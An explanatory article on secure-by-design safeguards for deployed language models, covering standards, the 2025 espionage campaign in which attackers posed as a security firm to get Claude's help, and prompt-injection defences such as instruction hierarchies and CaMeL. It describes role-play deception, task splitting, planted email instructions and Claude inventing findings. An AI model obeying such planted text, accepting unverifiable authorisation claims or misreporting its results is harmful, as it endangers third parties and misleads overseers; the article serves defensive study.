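# Secure-by-Design Safeguards for AI Models: Identity Checks, Misuse Monitoring and Defences Against Deception

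## What secure by design means for a deployed language model

Secure by design is the computer security principle that the maker of a product should build in protection from the start and answer for the result, instead of leaving customers to add protection later. Government cyber agencies first pressed the principle on makers of ordinary software, and since 2023 they have also applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). For a large language model, a program that generates text in reply to text, the principle now covers checking who the user is, watching for misuse as it happens, and making the model hard to deceive. The official texts contain a fair amount on logging, less on misuse, and no rule that a company must verify who its customers are.

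### How people reach a model

A deployed model is one that people outside the company that trained it can use. Members of the public might use it through the company's own app. A business might connect its software to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs communicate, or buy access from a cloud company such as Amazon or Google, which resells it alongside storage and computing power.

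How a user reaches the model largely determines who knows what about them. In its own app, the developer holds both the account and the conversation. When access is through an API, the developer's customer is often another company with its own customers, whom the developer may never identify. A reseller adds another party between the developer and the user.

On every route the model receives a prompt, the input (usually text) that directs its answer. Most products also send a system prompt. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) defines this as a predefined set of instructions that guides the model's behaviour, such as its tone or rules. An airline's system prompt might restrict the model to questions about bookings. The traveller normally doesn't see the system prompt, but the model processes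 it and the traveller's own words as one run of text.

### Where safeguards sit

A safeguard is any measure that makes harmful use of a model harder. Companies put safeguards in several places, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives a fairly complete list for one developer. Anthropic starts from a written usage policy, then trains its model, Claude, to decline requests such as those for malicious code. Anthropic also runs classifiers during conversations, which are separate automated systems that detect harmful requests and answers. These classifiers are versions of Claude, each prompted or tuned to detect a particular kind of violation, and several can run at once. When one detects a likely attempt to produce spam, for example, the system can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the answer. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the answer altogether.

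Other safeguards apply to user accounts. Anthropic warns users, closes accounts in severe cases and tries to block fraudulent sign-ups. Before Anthropic launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its testers concluded that the tool could help people generate and distribute spam, so the company built in a way to switch it off for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

Offline monitoring happens afterwards and covers many conversations. Anthropic's software summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for each account. This can expose an automated influence operation in which no single message looks wrong.

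All of these measures can fail by allowing misuse or by obstructing legitimate use. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for example by presenting a forbidden request as a scene in a novel. A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard flags or blocks. Much of the difficulty comes from dual use, where the same thing can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. A company's security staff may routinely run a script that looks for weak passwords on its network, but an intruder could use the same script to break in. A classifier may receive identically worded requests for the script from both.

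Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments in which models handle text), so even small error rates matter. The company says it must limit enforcement on harmless content. If a service handled a million harmless conversations a day, wrongly blocking one in a thousand would stop a thousand conversations daily.

### The rules of 1975

The design rules behind secure by design are much older than language models. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, asked how to stop one user of a shared computer from reading, changing or blocking another's information. They called preventing all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement", because designers could prove they had met it only by showing that they had anticipated every possible threat. Since nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, they offered eight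 design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious.

Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user has only the privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. Psychological acceptability means that protection must be easy to use, because otherwise people will not routinely apply it correctly.

The principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should refuse access unless permission has been given. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If a designer forgets to list someone who should have access, that person is turned away and the error soon comes to light. If the designer instead lists who should be kept out and forgets someone, that person gets in and the failure may go unnoticed.

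Most chat models have the wrong default by this standard, because they answer unless a safeguard detects a reason to refuse. When a classifier misses a harmful request, the user gets an answer and has no reason to complain, so the error can go unnoticed. Companies choose this default for commercial reasons, since people want a general assistant that can handle questions nobody listed in advance. Verified access, in which a company relaxes some safeguards for users whose identity and purpose it has checked, comes closer to the 1975 rule.

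Two of the remaining principles apply directly to models. Economy of mechanism means keeping the protective part of a system small and simple, so that people can inspect it line by line. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object for authority. The others are open design, separation of privilege and least common mechanism. Saltzer and Schroeder also discussed reliable records of break-ins as a partial substitute for prevention, but they were doubtful because a clever attacker could undo the record. They presented the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that violates one deserves careful review.

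### From software to AI

In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Lai and Spring wrote that AI is a type of software and so must be secure out of the box, with little or no extra configuration or cost for the customer. It should also respect basic privacy principles by default. They accepted that AI has some security problems of its own, but thought these mattered mainly once the rest of the system was secure. An attacker who can get in through a known vulnerability in the surrounding software doesn't need to trick the model.

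In November 2023 the British and American agencies, joined by agencies from sixteen other countries, turned the principle into guidance in *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The guidelines make the provider responsible because users usually cannot see enough of an AI system, or do not know enough, to judge its risks. The provider should therefore make the most secure setting the default. Where it cannot remove a risk, it should tell the people further down the supply chain what risk they are accepting.

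The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) reworked the guidance into thirteen principles, each with numbered provisions. The government planned from the start to offer the Code to ETSI as the basis for an international standard. ETSI published a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted the full European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. Its provisions match the Code's almost word for word. In both documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

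| Matter | NCSC, 2023 | UK government and ETSI, 2025 | Provisions (UK; ETSI) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Put access controls on APIs, models and data | Developers and operators *shall* review access controls; developers who offer an API *shall* mitigate attacks made through it, for example with rate limits | 6.1, 6.2; 5.2.2-1, 5.2.2-2 |
| Permissions | Apply least privilege | The system *shall* have only the permissions on other systems that its function requires | 2.6; 5.1.2-6 |
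| Logging | Log prompts, within privacy law, to investigate compromise or misuse | Operators *shall* log system and user actions, and *should* analyse the logs | 12.1, 12.2; 5.4.2-1, 5.4.2-2 |
| Misuse | Apply controls that prevent malicious use | Developers and operators *should* make users aware of prohibited uses | 4.5; 5.1.4-5 |

The last row is surprising because the 2023 guidelines contain a plain instruction to prevent malicious use, while the nearest equivalent in the Code and the standard is a recommendation to tell users what they may not do. The stated purposes of logging also narrowed. In 2023 they included investigating misuse; in 2025 they are security compliance, incident investigation and fixing vulnerabilities, and none of the provisions contains the word "misuse".

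None of the three texts includes identity verification in the strong sense of using documents or records to check that users are who they claim to be. The access provisions are about protecting the system from attack, and a company could meet them with an ordinary login. The only provision in the Code and the standard that uses the word "authenticate" refers to a company's own assets, such as its models and data.

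The three texts set firmer rules for telling users how their data is handled than for limiting that handling. The ETSI standard requires operators to tell users where and how the system stores and uses their data, including whether employees review it. Under the NCSC guidelines, providers should also treat logs as sensitive data. None of the three texts sets a maximum period for keeping logs.

### What is binding, and what is in force

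None of these documents is legally binding on its own. The Code is voluntary, so its "shall" applies only to those who have chosen to follow it. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* is also voluntary, and software makers who sign it promise a good-faith effort towards a list of goals within a year.

The ETSI standard has a more formal status. National standards bodies had to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard by 30 September 2026, but this duty did not extend to the companies that make or run models. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025, and its catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directives or regulations. A company becomes bound when a contract or a law requires it to follow the standard. The EU's AI Act is binding law, but ETSI cites it to show how the standard's roles correspond to the Act's, and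 lists it among references that are not required for conformance.

Political support has also shifted. In April 2025, Cybersecurity Dive reported that the two officials who led CISA's Secure by Design campaign were leaving the government, which put the campaign's future in doubt. According to TechCentral.ie's *CISA's Secure by Design initiative in limbo after key leaders resign*, the agency's acting director said that the approach would "evolve" but that CISA remained committed to its principles.

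CISA continued to publish with its partners. On 1 May 2026, it joined the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK in issuing guidance on AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to plan and take actions with other software (CISA, 2026). The guidance, which is also not law, is summarised by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) as gradual deployment on low-risk tasks, with strict privilege controls, continuous monitoring and strong identity management.

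### Whose security?

The phrase "secure by design" mixes two aims, protecting the customer from attackers and protecting everyone else from harm the customer might cause.

CISA's definition covers only the protection of customers. Lai and Spring quote it as reasonable protection against "malicious cyber actors successfully gaining access to devices, data, and connected infrastructure". The 2023 instruction to prevent malicious use concerns the protection of third parties. British ministers combined the two in the foreword to the *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*, where they called built-in security "a key safeguard against misuse". Built-in security is a safeguard against a stranger taking over someone else's system, but it does much less to stop a paying customer with bad intentions.

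Suppose a company sells access to a model through an API. It encrypts its data, repairs flaws promptly and requires a second login step, and no customer's information has leaked. A customer signs in with their own password and asks for five hundred messages in the style of a bank's fraud department, each to a named pensioner. The model writes them. Every access was authorised, and the system meets CISA's definition of secure by design, but it does not protect the pensioners, who are not customers and have no settings to adjust.

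ETSI does have a category for people like them, "affected entities", who need not use the system themselves. Only one provision mentions them, a recommendation that developers and operators support them during and after a cyber security incident. In their 1975 paper, Saltzer and Schroeder described a kind of control that continues after a system has released information, and gave the example of a tax adviser who may see a client's income but must not pass it to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They knew of few systems that attempted this, and considered the existing mechanisms incomplete.

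The two aims can also conflict. To catch the customer who writes to pensioners, a company has to read or at least scan what customers write, and probably keep some of it. Attackers would want those stored conversations. A company that keeps nothing protects its honest customers' secrets better, but it learns less about who is misusing the model.

### Can a language model be secure at all?

Applying economy of mechanism to language models faces a serious objection. The principle assumes a protective part small enough for people to read line by line, and for some small programs engineers can also prove mathematically that certain errors cannot occur. People cannot read a language model this way, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training. Its input can also be any sentence in any language.

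In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, compares language models with databases. For years attackers could type database commands into an ordinary field on a web page, and the database would run them. Programmers solved this with queries that keep commands separate from data, so that the database never treats what a visitor types as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, whether that text came from the developer, the user or a stranger's web page. David C concludes that prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads for its user) may never be fully cured, and that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

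The problem extends to social engineering, meaning attempts to make a model act wrongly by deceiving or pressuring it. If a user claims to be testing their own employer's network, the model receives that claim as more text and cannot check it on its own. The UK government and ETSI both acknowledge, in the same words, that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls.

The usual reply is to secure what surrounds the model instead of asking for proof about the model itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) presents this as standard practice for any system with an untrusted component. It describes a reference monitor, a separate program that checks every request from the untrusted part against a security policy. If someone deceives an agent into trying to delete a company's files, the monitor refuses because the policy does not allow it, however persuasive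 the deception was. The monitor can be small and conventional, so the 1975 rules apply again. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, make the same case for agents at large scale, though AgentSandbox, the system they use to illustrate it, is a conceptual framework.

Limiting an agent's permissions is harder than it sounds. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) contrasts agents with Android apps, each of which runs inside a fixed compartment. With an agent, there may be no developer to write the access policy, only a user who describes a task in ordinary language and may know nothing about security. A request such as "Sort out my travel for next week" does not specify which accounts the agent may open. Agents that operate a whole browser or desktop are particularly hard to confine. The paper still treats least privilege as necessary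 and recommends combining it with defences that separate instructions from data.

The other half of the reply is defence in depth, which means using several different safeguards so that if one fails, the others can still prevent the harm. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends it for agents, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found developers adopting it across training, deployment and monitoring. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reproduces a common picture of the idea, a stack of Swiss cheese slices in which the solid part of one slice covers the holes in another.

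How much layered safeguards help depends on whether they miss the same requests. If three safeguards each miss one harmful request in ten and their misses are unrelated, one harmful request in a thousand gets past all three, but the figure could stay at one in ten if the same disguise works against them all. Safeguards that judge the same text by similar methods may well miss the same requests. Adding safeguards also increases false positives. Three that each block 1% of harmless requests, for unrelated reasons, together block almost 3%.

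Permissions and layers help with the two aims to different degrees. A permission limits what a model can do to other systems, so it contains a deceived agent quite well. It does not prevent the five hundred messages to pensioners, because the harm is in the text itself and the model needs no access to other systems to write it. Against that customer, a company can rely only on the model's training, classifiers, rules about who gets an account and whatever the company notices afterwards.

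## The 2025 espionage campaign in which attackers posed as a security firm

In September 2025 a group of hackers used Claude to break into organisations in several countries, after telling the model that they worked in computer security and were running defensive tests. Permission limits could not contain them because they decided which tools Claude could use, so Anthropic had to rely on its other safeguards. The main account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025).

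### The campaign

Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The operators targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They used Claude Code, a product in which Claude writes and runs programs on its own, and connected it to security tools that anyone can download. They also built software that divided each attack into small jobs, gave the jobs to separate instances of Claude and tracked the results. Most attempts failed, but Anthropic confirmed a handful of intrusions.

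Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, and Claude stopped for their approval before serious steps, such as going from examining a system to attacking it. In a shorter summary under the same title, Anthropic said people made perhaps four to six of these decisions per hacking campaign.

Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and investigated it for ten days. It closed accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that studies its models' dangerous capabilities, testified about the case under oath that December. According to the hearing transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm.

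### A claim that the model could not check

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks, and the operators used role play to get round this. They claimed to be employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms and said that Claude was helping with defensive testing. In the shorter summary, they instead told Claude that it was itself an employee of such a firm. Anthropic called the role play "social engineering" of the model.

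The lie was plausible because companies do hire outsiders to attack their systems, so that they can repair weak points before a real intruder finds them. Graham told the committee that legitimate defenders use many of the tools in this campaign. A test is legitimate if the system's owner has agreed to it, normally through a contract between two companies.

An employee of a security firm who had doubts about a job could ring the client, but Claude had only the conversation and whatever its tools could fetch. If it had asked for proof, the operators could have supplied a letter of authorisation, which would have been more text from the same people. A web search might have confirmed that the firm existed, but not that the operators worked there or that any client had agreed to the work. Claude could not show that the claim was false either, since an honest tester might have written the same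 words and would have had no better way to prove them inside the conversation.

Suppose that 1,000 people tell a model they are carrying out an authorised test, and 10 of them are lying. If the liars write exactly what honest testers write, the chance that any given person is lying is 1% both before and after the model reads the claim (the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is one). A model that accepts the claim helps all 10 attackers, while one that rejects it turns away 990 honest testers. Further training helps only if liars are careless and write something an honest tester would not, because otherwise the text contains no difference to learn from.

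A developer can set a different policy for each kind of task. Explaining a well-known flaw to all 1,000 people adds little risk, even though 10 of them mean harm. But if the task is to run an attack on a named bank, the developer might reasonably refuse everyone whose authority nobody has checked in some other way.

The operators also split the work into jobs that each looked legitimate on their own, and Claude carried them out without the wider context. Graham testified that the group created many accounts, in which separate instances of Claude handled parts of the attacks on different targets, and routed its traffic through a network that hid its origin. So even a much more sceptical model would have lacked most of the evidence. Testers routinely check a single client's network for weak points. Checking 30 organisations at once looks much odder, but probably no single instance of Claude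 had all 30 in its context.

Models can also give way to pressure milder than an elaborate false identity. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled experiments in which ordinary persuasion techniques raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% across 126,000 conversations with three models.

### What refusing would cost

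At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner said "there should be an instant flag" when someone asks for help finding their own vulnerabilities, because the person may have a nefarious purpose.

Security staff spend much of their work looking for vulnerabilities in their own systems, so nearly all of them would be flagged. If the model refused flagged requests, it would be of little use to the people who repair systems. If a reviewer or a second program examined those requests instead, honest users would lose less time but more privacy. The reviewer would be reading about unrepaired weaknesses in real companies, which those companies have good reason to keep secret.

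Honest researchers already complain about refusals. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who asked why models gave these attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when everyone else had to deal with "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips". Tentler misread the number, which is Claude's share of the work, not the rate at which it complied. Anthropic's report has no figure for how often Claude refused. But his complaint about stonewalling is fair, because refusals can hinder honest testers more than attackers. An attacker with time to spare can keep rewording a refused request, while a tester with a deadline may give up.

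### How Anthropic noticed

Anthropic wrote that the sustained nature of the group's attack eventually triggered detection. At its peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate no human team could match.

Graham told the committee that Anthropic runs several systems to detect suspicious activity, including classifiers for cyber misuse and YARA rules, which are patterns that security analysts write to search for known signs of malicious activity. One of these systems triggered the human investigation, but he did not specify which.

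The other safeguards did less. Claude's safety training failed once the operators posed as a security firm. The group opened many accounts, so whatever checks Anthropic made at sign-up did not keep it out. Any safeguard that judged requests one at a time had little evidence of misuse, because the operators had designed the individual requests to look harmless. The report gives no dates for the successful intrusions, so it is hard to know how many of them faster detection would have prevented.

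Anthropic needed a good deal of information about customers to catch the group this way. Graham testified that the operators followed the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks, and observed Chinese national holidays. That helped Anthropic attribute the campaign, but a company that can detect these patterns can also work out any other customer's daily routine. It also has to keep records long enough to compare them across accounts.

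### What the critics doubted

Many security researchers were unimpressed by the report, in part because they thought it gave too little evidence. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, who objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as internet addresses and the fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can search for in their own systems. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a security specialist who goes by djnn similarly objected that Anthropic had not named the tools or explained who was at risk, and that outsiders could verify little of the story.

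Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it. That may well have helped those recipients, but everyone else had to rely on Anthropic's word. MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, which many security teams use, now has an entry for the campaign. *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* describes the group as having a "likely China nexus", but it relies largely on Anthropic's own account and so adds little confirmation.

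The critics also doubted how much Claude had contributed. Ars Technica noted that the tools had existed for years and few of the attacks worked, and asked whether more conventional methods might have succeeded more often. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but noted that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had stepped in or how reliable the results were. Anthropic itself had reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The operators therefore had to check everything. A day after publication, Anthropic also had to correct its summary, which had given the speed as thousands of requests per second.

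The 80 to 90% figure is rough at best. The report applies it to tactical work and puts the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort", while Graham's written testimony applies the same percentages to the campaign's tasks. The human share could be even smaller if measured by time. In one example in the report, Claude works for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. But none of these measures seems to include the work of building the software that ran the campaign, which Klein told CyberScoop was done by people and was the hardest part.

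Klein's own claim is more modest than the headlines and easier to believe. He thought the work would have taken a team of about ten without Claude, and that Claude let a human operator do far more than before. Graham agreed that the campaign used no fundamentally new techniques. On this reading, Claude mainly saved labour, which still matters a lot to attackers deciding how many organisations to target.

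Some observers found the attribution to a Chinese state group odd. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that such a group would probably have built something in-house if it wanted secrecy, and wondered whether these hackers had wanted the publicity. Anthropic pointed to the group's infrastructure, targets and working hours, and Klein said there was other evidence that he could not disclose. Outsiders can't determine who was responsible, but the answer makes little difference to the design of safeguards, since a criminal could have told Claude the same lie.

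Critics also questioned Anthropic's motives for publishing the report. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that regulation would wipe out open-source models. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card, a security researcher, calling the report "a marketing stunt". Anthropic did stand to gain. Its report advises security teams to try AI for defence, which Anthropic sells, and Graham used the case in Congress to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips to China. LeCun also had an interest, because Meta had released open models of its own. And announcing that its product had helped spies get into government agencies must have been uncomfortable for Anthropic.

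Most of this dispute is about what Claude achieved once it was cooperating. There was less doubt that the attackers had posed as a security firm, although Anthropic is the only source for this and Tentler refused to believe that attackers could get so much more out of the models than other people. Given the persuasion experiments, the deception is probably the least surprising part of the account.

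### What changed, and what came next

In the November report, Anthropic said it had improved its classifiers for cyber misuse. It was also building prototypes to detect autonomous attacks early and developing ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes further changes Anthropic had made by the following June. Safeguards on its most capable models automatically blocked individual requests for prohibited activity, such as developing ransomware or extracting data in bulk. The company had also begun to route riskier dual-use work through a programme that checks security professionals' credentials outside the conversation, since the model had no way to verify from within it who was asking.

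The same paper analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and compares GTG-1002 with the rest. The group received the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale, yet it used 30 catalogued attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users and fewer than several low-risk users. GTG-1002 stood out because it chained ordinary techniques together with little human help. A safeguard that counted techniques or looked for unusual ones would not have identified the group.

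Guru and colleagues also found that the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the sample is not random, because the company chose accounts it had enough detail about.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reports that every class of attacker it investigated had by then adopted GTG-1002's methods. Some had downloaded public software that does much of what the group had to build itself. This time the company published indicators of compromise for several operations, which partly answers Beaumont's objection. The cyber cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found none on its stronger Fable and Mythos models and credits their safeguards, though those models were also newer.

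Several of the cases show that identity claims can be unreliable even when someone checks them. One French-speaking activist attacked European political organisations for a month using stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the model's provider. The activist did not need to invent an employer, because the activity appeared to come from the keys' real owners. Another group, GTG-50020, used automation to get through identity checks on exchanges and marketplaces. It also lured people into completing genuine checks on a lookalike site, then took over the sessions they had verified.

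In other cases a claim to be a security professional would have been partly true. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group that targeted about fifty organisations were undergraduates. One had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job at another. Another attacker, who had broken into two companies and extorted them, claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from them. Bug bounties are rewards that companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. A background check on either person might have found real security work, but it would not have shown whether the owner of the next target had agreed to any testing.

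Users can also hide their purpose in much simpler ways than claiming a false job. A Russian-speaking operator who ran propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic used Claude to score the station's staff. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, the operator kept the weighting but gave it a neutral name.

### Where each measure could have stopped the campaign

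Identity verification could have stopped GTG-1002 at sign-up. The group needed many accounts, and requiring a real person's documents for each would have made the campaign slower and more expensive to set up. The campaign might still have been possible, since a state can supply people and documents, and an attacker with a stolen API key avoids the check. Every ordinary customer would also have had to hand over documents to hinder a few attackers.

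Anthropic could have made a narrower check later, when the operators first asked for work against a named organisation, to confirm that the organisation had agreed. For example, it could have asked for a code to appear on the target's website, which a real client could arrange quickly but an outsider could not. Claude already paused for approval at the serious steps, but the attackers were the ones giving it. A consent check would need little personal data, though it would not suit every job, since someone studying downloaded software, for example, has no client to ask.

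A model that was harder to deceive could in principle have refused when the attackers first claimed to be a security firm, but it would also have turned away honest testers who made the same claim. It would have had a better chance of detecting the deception towards the end, though the attackers had already broken in by then. In the successful intrusions, Claude sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. A tester may need to prove that an intruder could take the data, but has little reason to rank it for a spy agency. A model that compared each new request with the stated purpose might have stopped at that point, provided that the same instance had both in its context.

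Monitoring could have stopped the campaign at more stages than the other safeguards. Real-time monitoring might have blocked the bulk extraction of data, as Anthropic's newer safeguards are meant to do, even if Claude had accepted the whole story about testing. To prevent the break-ins as well, Anthropic would have had to connect the accounts while the group was still examining its targets. At that stage, the evidence was many similar, individually innocent requests from seemingly unrelated customers. An alarm sensitive enough to go off then would probably also go off for a busy security firm with 30 real clients.

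## Agents that read untrusted text: trained priorities, separated design and action checks

In the espionage campaign, Claude's own users deceived it. In prompt injection, a third party deceives the model by planting instructions in text it will read for a user, who is the victim. Verifying the user's identity does not help, because the user is honest. Developers have tried training models to trust some sources more than others, building agents so that nothing they read can add to their plan, and checking actions before the agent takes them.

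### A newsletter with instructions for the assistant

Maria asks an AI assistant to sort this morning's email into folders for work, family and newsletters, and to send her brother Tom the date of the school concert, which is in one of the messages. Another message, a garden centre newsletter, contains an instruction in small grey type below the offers for any assistant processing the message to file it under work and forward it to everyone in the address book.

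The language model in the assistant receives Maria's request and the newsletter as one continuous text. Maria also asked for filing and sending, so the line doesn't look out of place. If the assistant obeys it, Maria's friends just get some information about tulips, but an attacker could use the same method to do much more harm. In an example from OpenAI, an email misleads an agent into finding the user's bank statements and sharing them with the attacker.

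Real attacks can be far better written than the garden centre's. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. It reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and lists ordinary tasks such as finalising job descriptions. It then says that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles and should submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails for information about a new employee process.

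### Training a model to rank its instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), from OpenAI, compares a language model with an operating system, which lets its own core code do anything and gives ordinary programs fewer privileges. The paper argued that language models had no such levels and treated every instruction, even a stranger's, as if it came from the core. It proposed training models to follow the more privileged source when instructions conflict. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists the sources from most to least privileged: safety policies in system messages, guidance from developers, requests from users and information found online. Maria's newsletter reaches the model through an email tool, so it belongs at the bottom.

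For the 2024 work, the researchers trained GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on made-up conversations containing conflicting instructions, using sample answers and human feedback. They taught it to follow lower-ranked instructions when these were compatible with higher-ranked ones, because a model that ignored every instruction in an email would fail at some legitimate tasks. If Maria asks the assistant to book concert tickets in the way the school's message explains, it has to follow the school's steps. The garden centre has also put commands into Maria's inbox, but only the school's are legitimate, because she asked the assistant to follow them.

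In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) explain why it is hard to train a model to rank instructions correctly. A model may fail a test because it is bad at following instructions in general, not because it ranked them wrongly. It can also learn to refuse too much, which looks like caution. They trained GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, on a dataset of tasks whose answers a program can check, and generated new attacks on it during training. Its average robustness score across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Guo and colleagues report minimal loss of capability.

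The average covers several kinds of conflict, so 5.9% is only a rough guide to the chance that a hostile email succeeds. If a model resisted 94.1% of hostile emails, and each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a sender who tried twelve times would succeed at least once about half the time, at almost no cost.

Other researchers have changed different parts of the method. FocalLoRA (Shi and colleagues, 2025) adjusts only the model components that respond to conflicts between instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels of trust and accounts for the severity of each violation during training. A tool result that overrides the platform's safety rules counts as especially serious.

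*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (October 2026) pairs two text-processing instructions and runs a small program for each to produce the answer that obeys it, so nobody has to write the answers by hand. The model then learns which answer to prefer. But the training covers conflicts between a system prompt and a user, so it doesn't address Maria's problem.

Fixed tests probably make all of this work look more effective than it is. The model that Guo and colleagues trained reached the ceiling of OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection against agents, but the attacks in that test did not adapt to the model, as human attackers do. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports a contest in which 464 testers made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, trying to hijack an agent without its user noticing. Every model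 proved vulnerable. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 rarely succeeded when they came directly through the chat, but succeeded more often through tools and outside content, which are the routes that matter to Maria.

Training is still worthwhile. It does little harm to honest users as long as the model doesn't start refusing ordinary work, and it requires no private data beyond what the assistant already reads. But it only lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, and attackers can choose how many times to try.

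### Writing the plan before reading the email

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) does not rely on the model to resist. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent between two language models. The planning model can start actions but never reads untrusted text, while the reading model handles untrusted text but has no power to act. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the design in detail. For Maria's request, it would work roughly like this:

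1. The planning model receives Maria's request and a description of the available tools, but none of her email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python. The program fetches this morning's messages, gets a label for each from the reading model and moves each message to the matching folder. It then gets the concert date from the reading model, finds Tom's address in the address book and sends him the date.
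2. An interpreter, which is conventional software and not a language model, runs the program. As it fetches the messages, it tags each with its source and with the people who may read it.
3. The reading model reads the newsletter. It has no tools, and the program accepts only "work", "family" or "newsletters" as an answer. The grey type might fool it into answering "work", and then the newsletter would land in the wrong folder. It would go no further, because the program has no step for forwarding messages.
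4. The reading model finds the concert date in the school's message. The interpreter tags the date as having come from email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the step against rules that somebody wrote in advance. One rule might allow a message only if the recipient's address came from Maria or her address book. Tom's did, so he gets the date.

The rule in the last step matters because an attacker can change the data without changing the plan. If Tom were missing from the address book, the program might take his address from his latest email. A stranger posing as Tom could then email a "new address", and without the rule the program would follow Maria's plan and send the message to the stranger. With the rule, the interpreter blocks the step because the tag shows that the address came from an email. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient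 address as an example of what CaMeL stops. The rule would also block a genuine new address from Tom, so Maria would have to confirm it herself.

CaMeL applies its rules only when the program reaches the relevant step, by which time the agent may already have moved half the inbox into new folders. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before it runs. One of its rules is AG(call_send_direct_msg → recipient_trusted). AG means "at every point on every possible path", so the program must never send a direct message to a recipient taken from an untrusted source. A value computed from several sources takes the tag of the least trusted one. If a program breaks a rule, the checker returns the path on which it does so, and the planning model tries again. CaMeLoT assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe programs.

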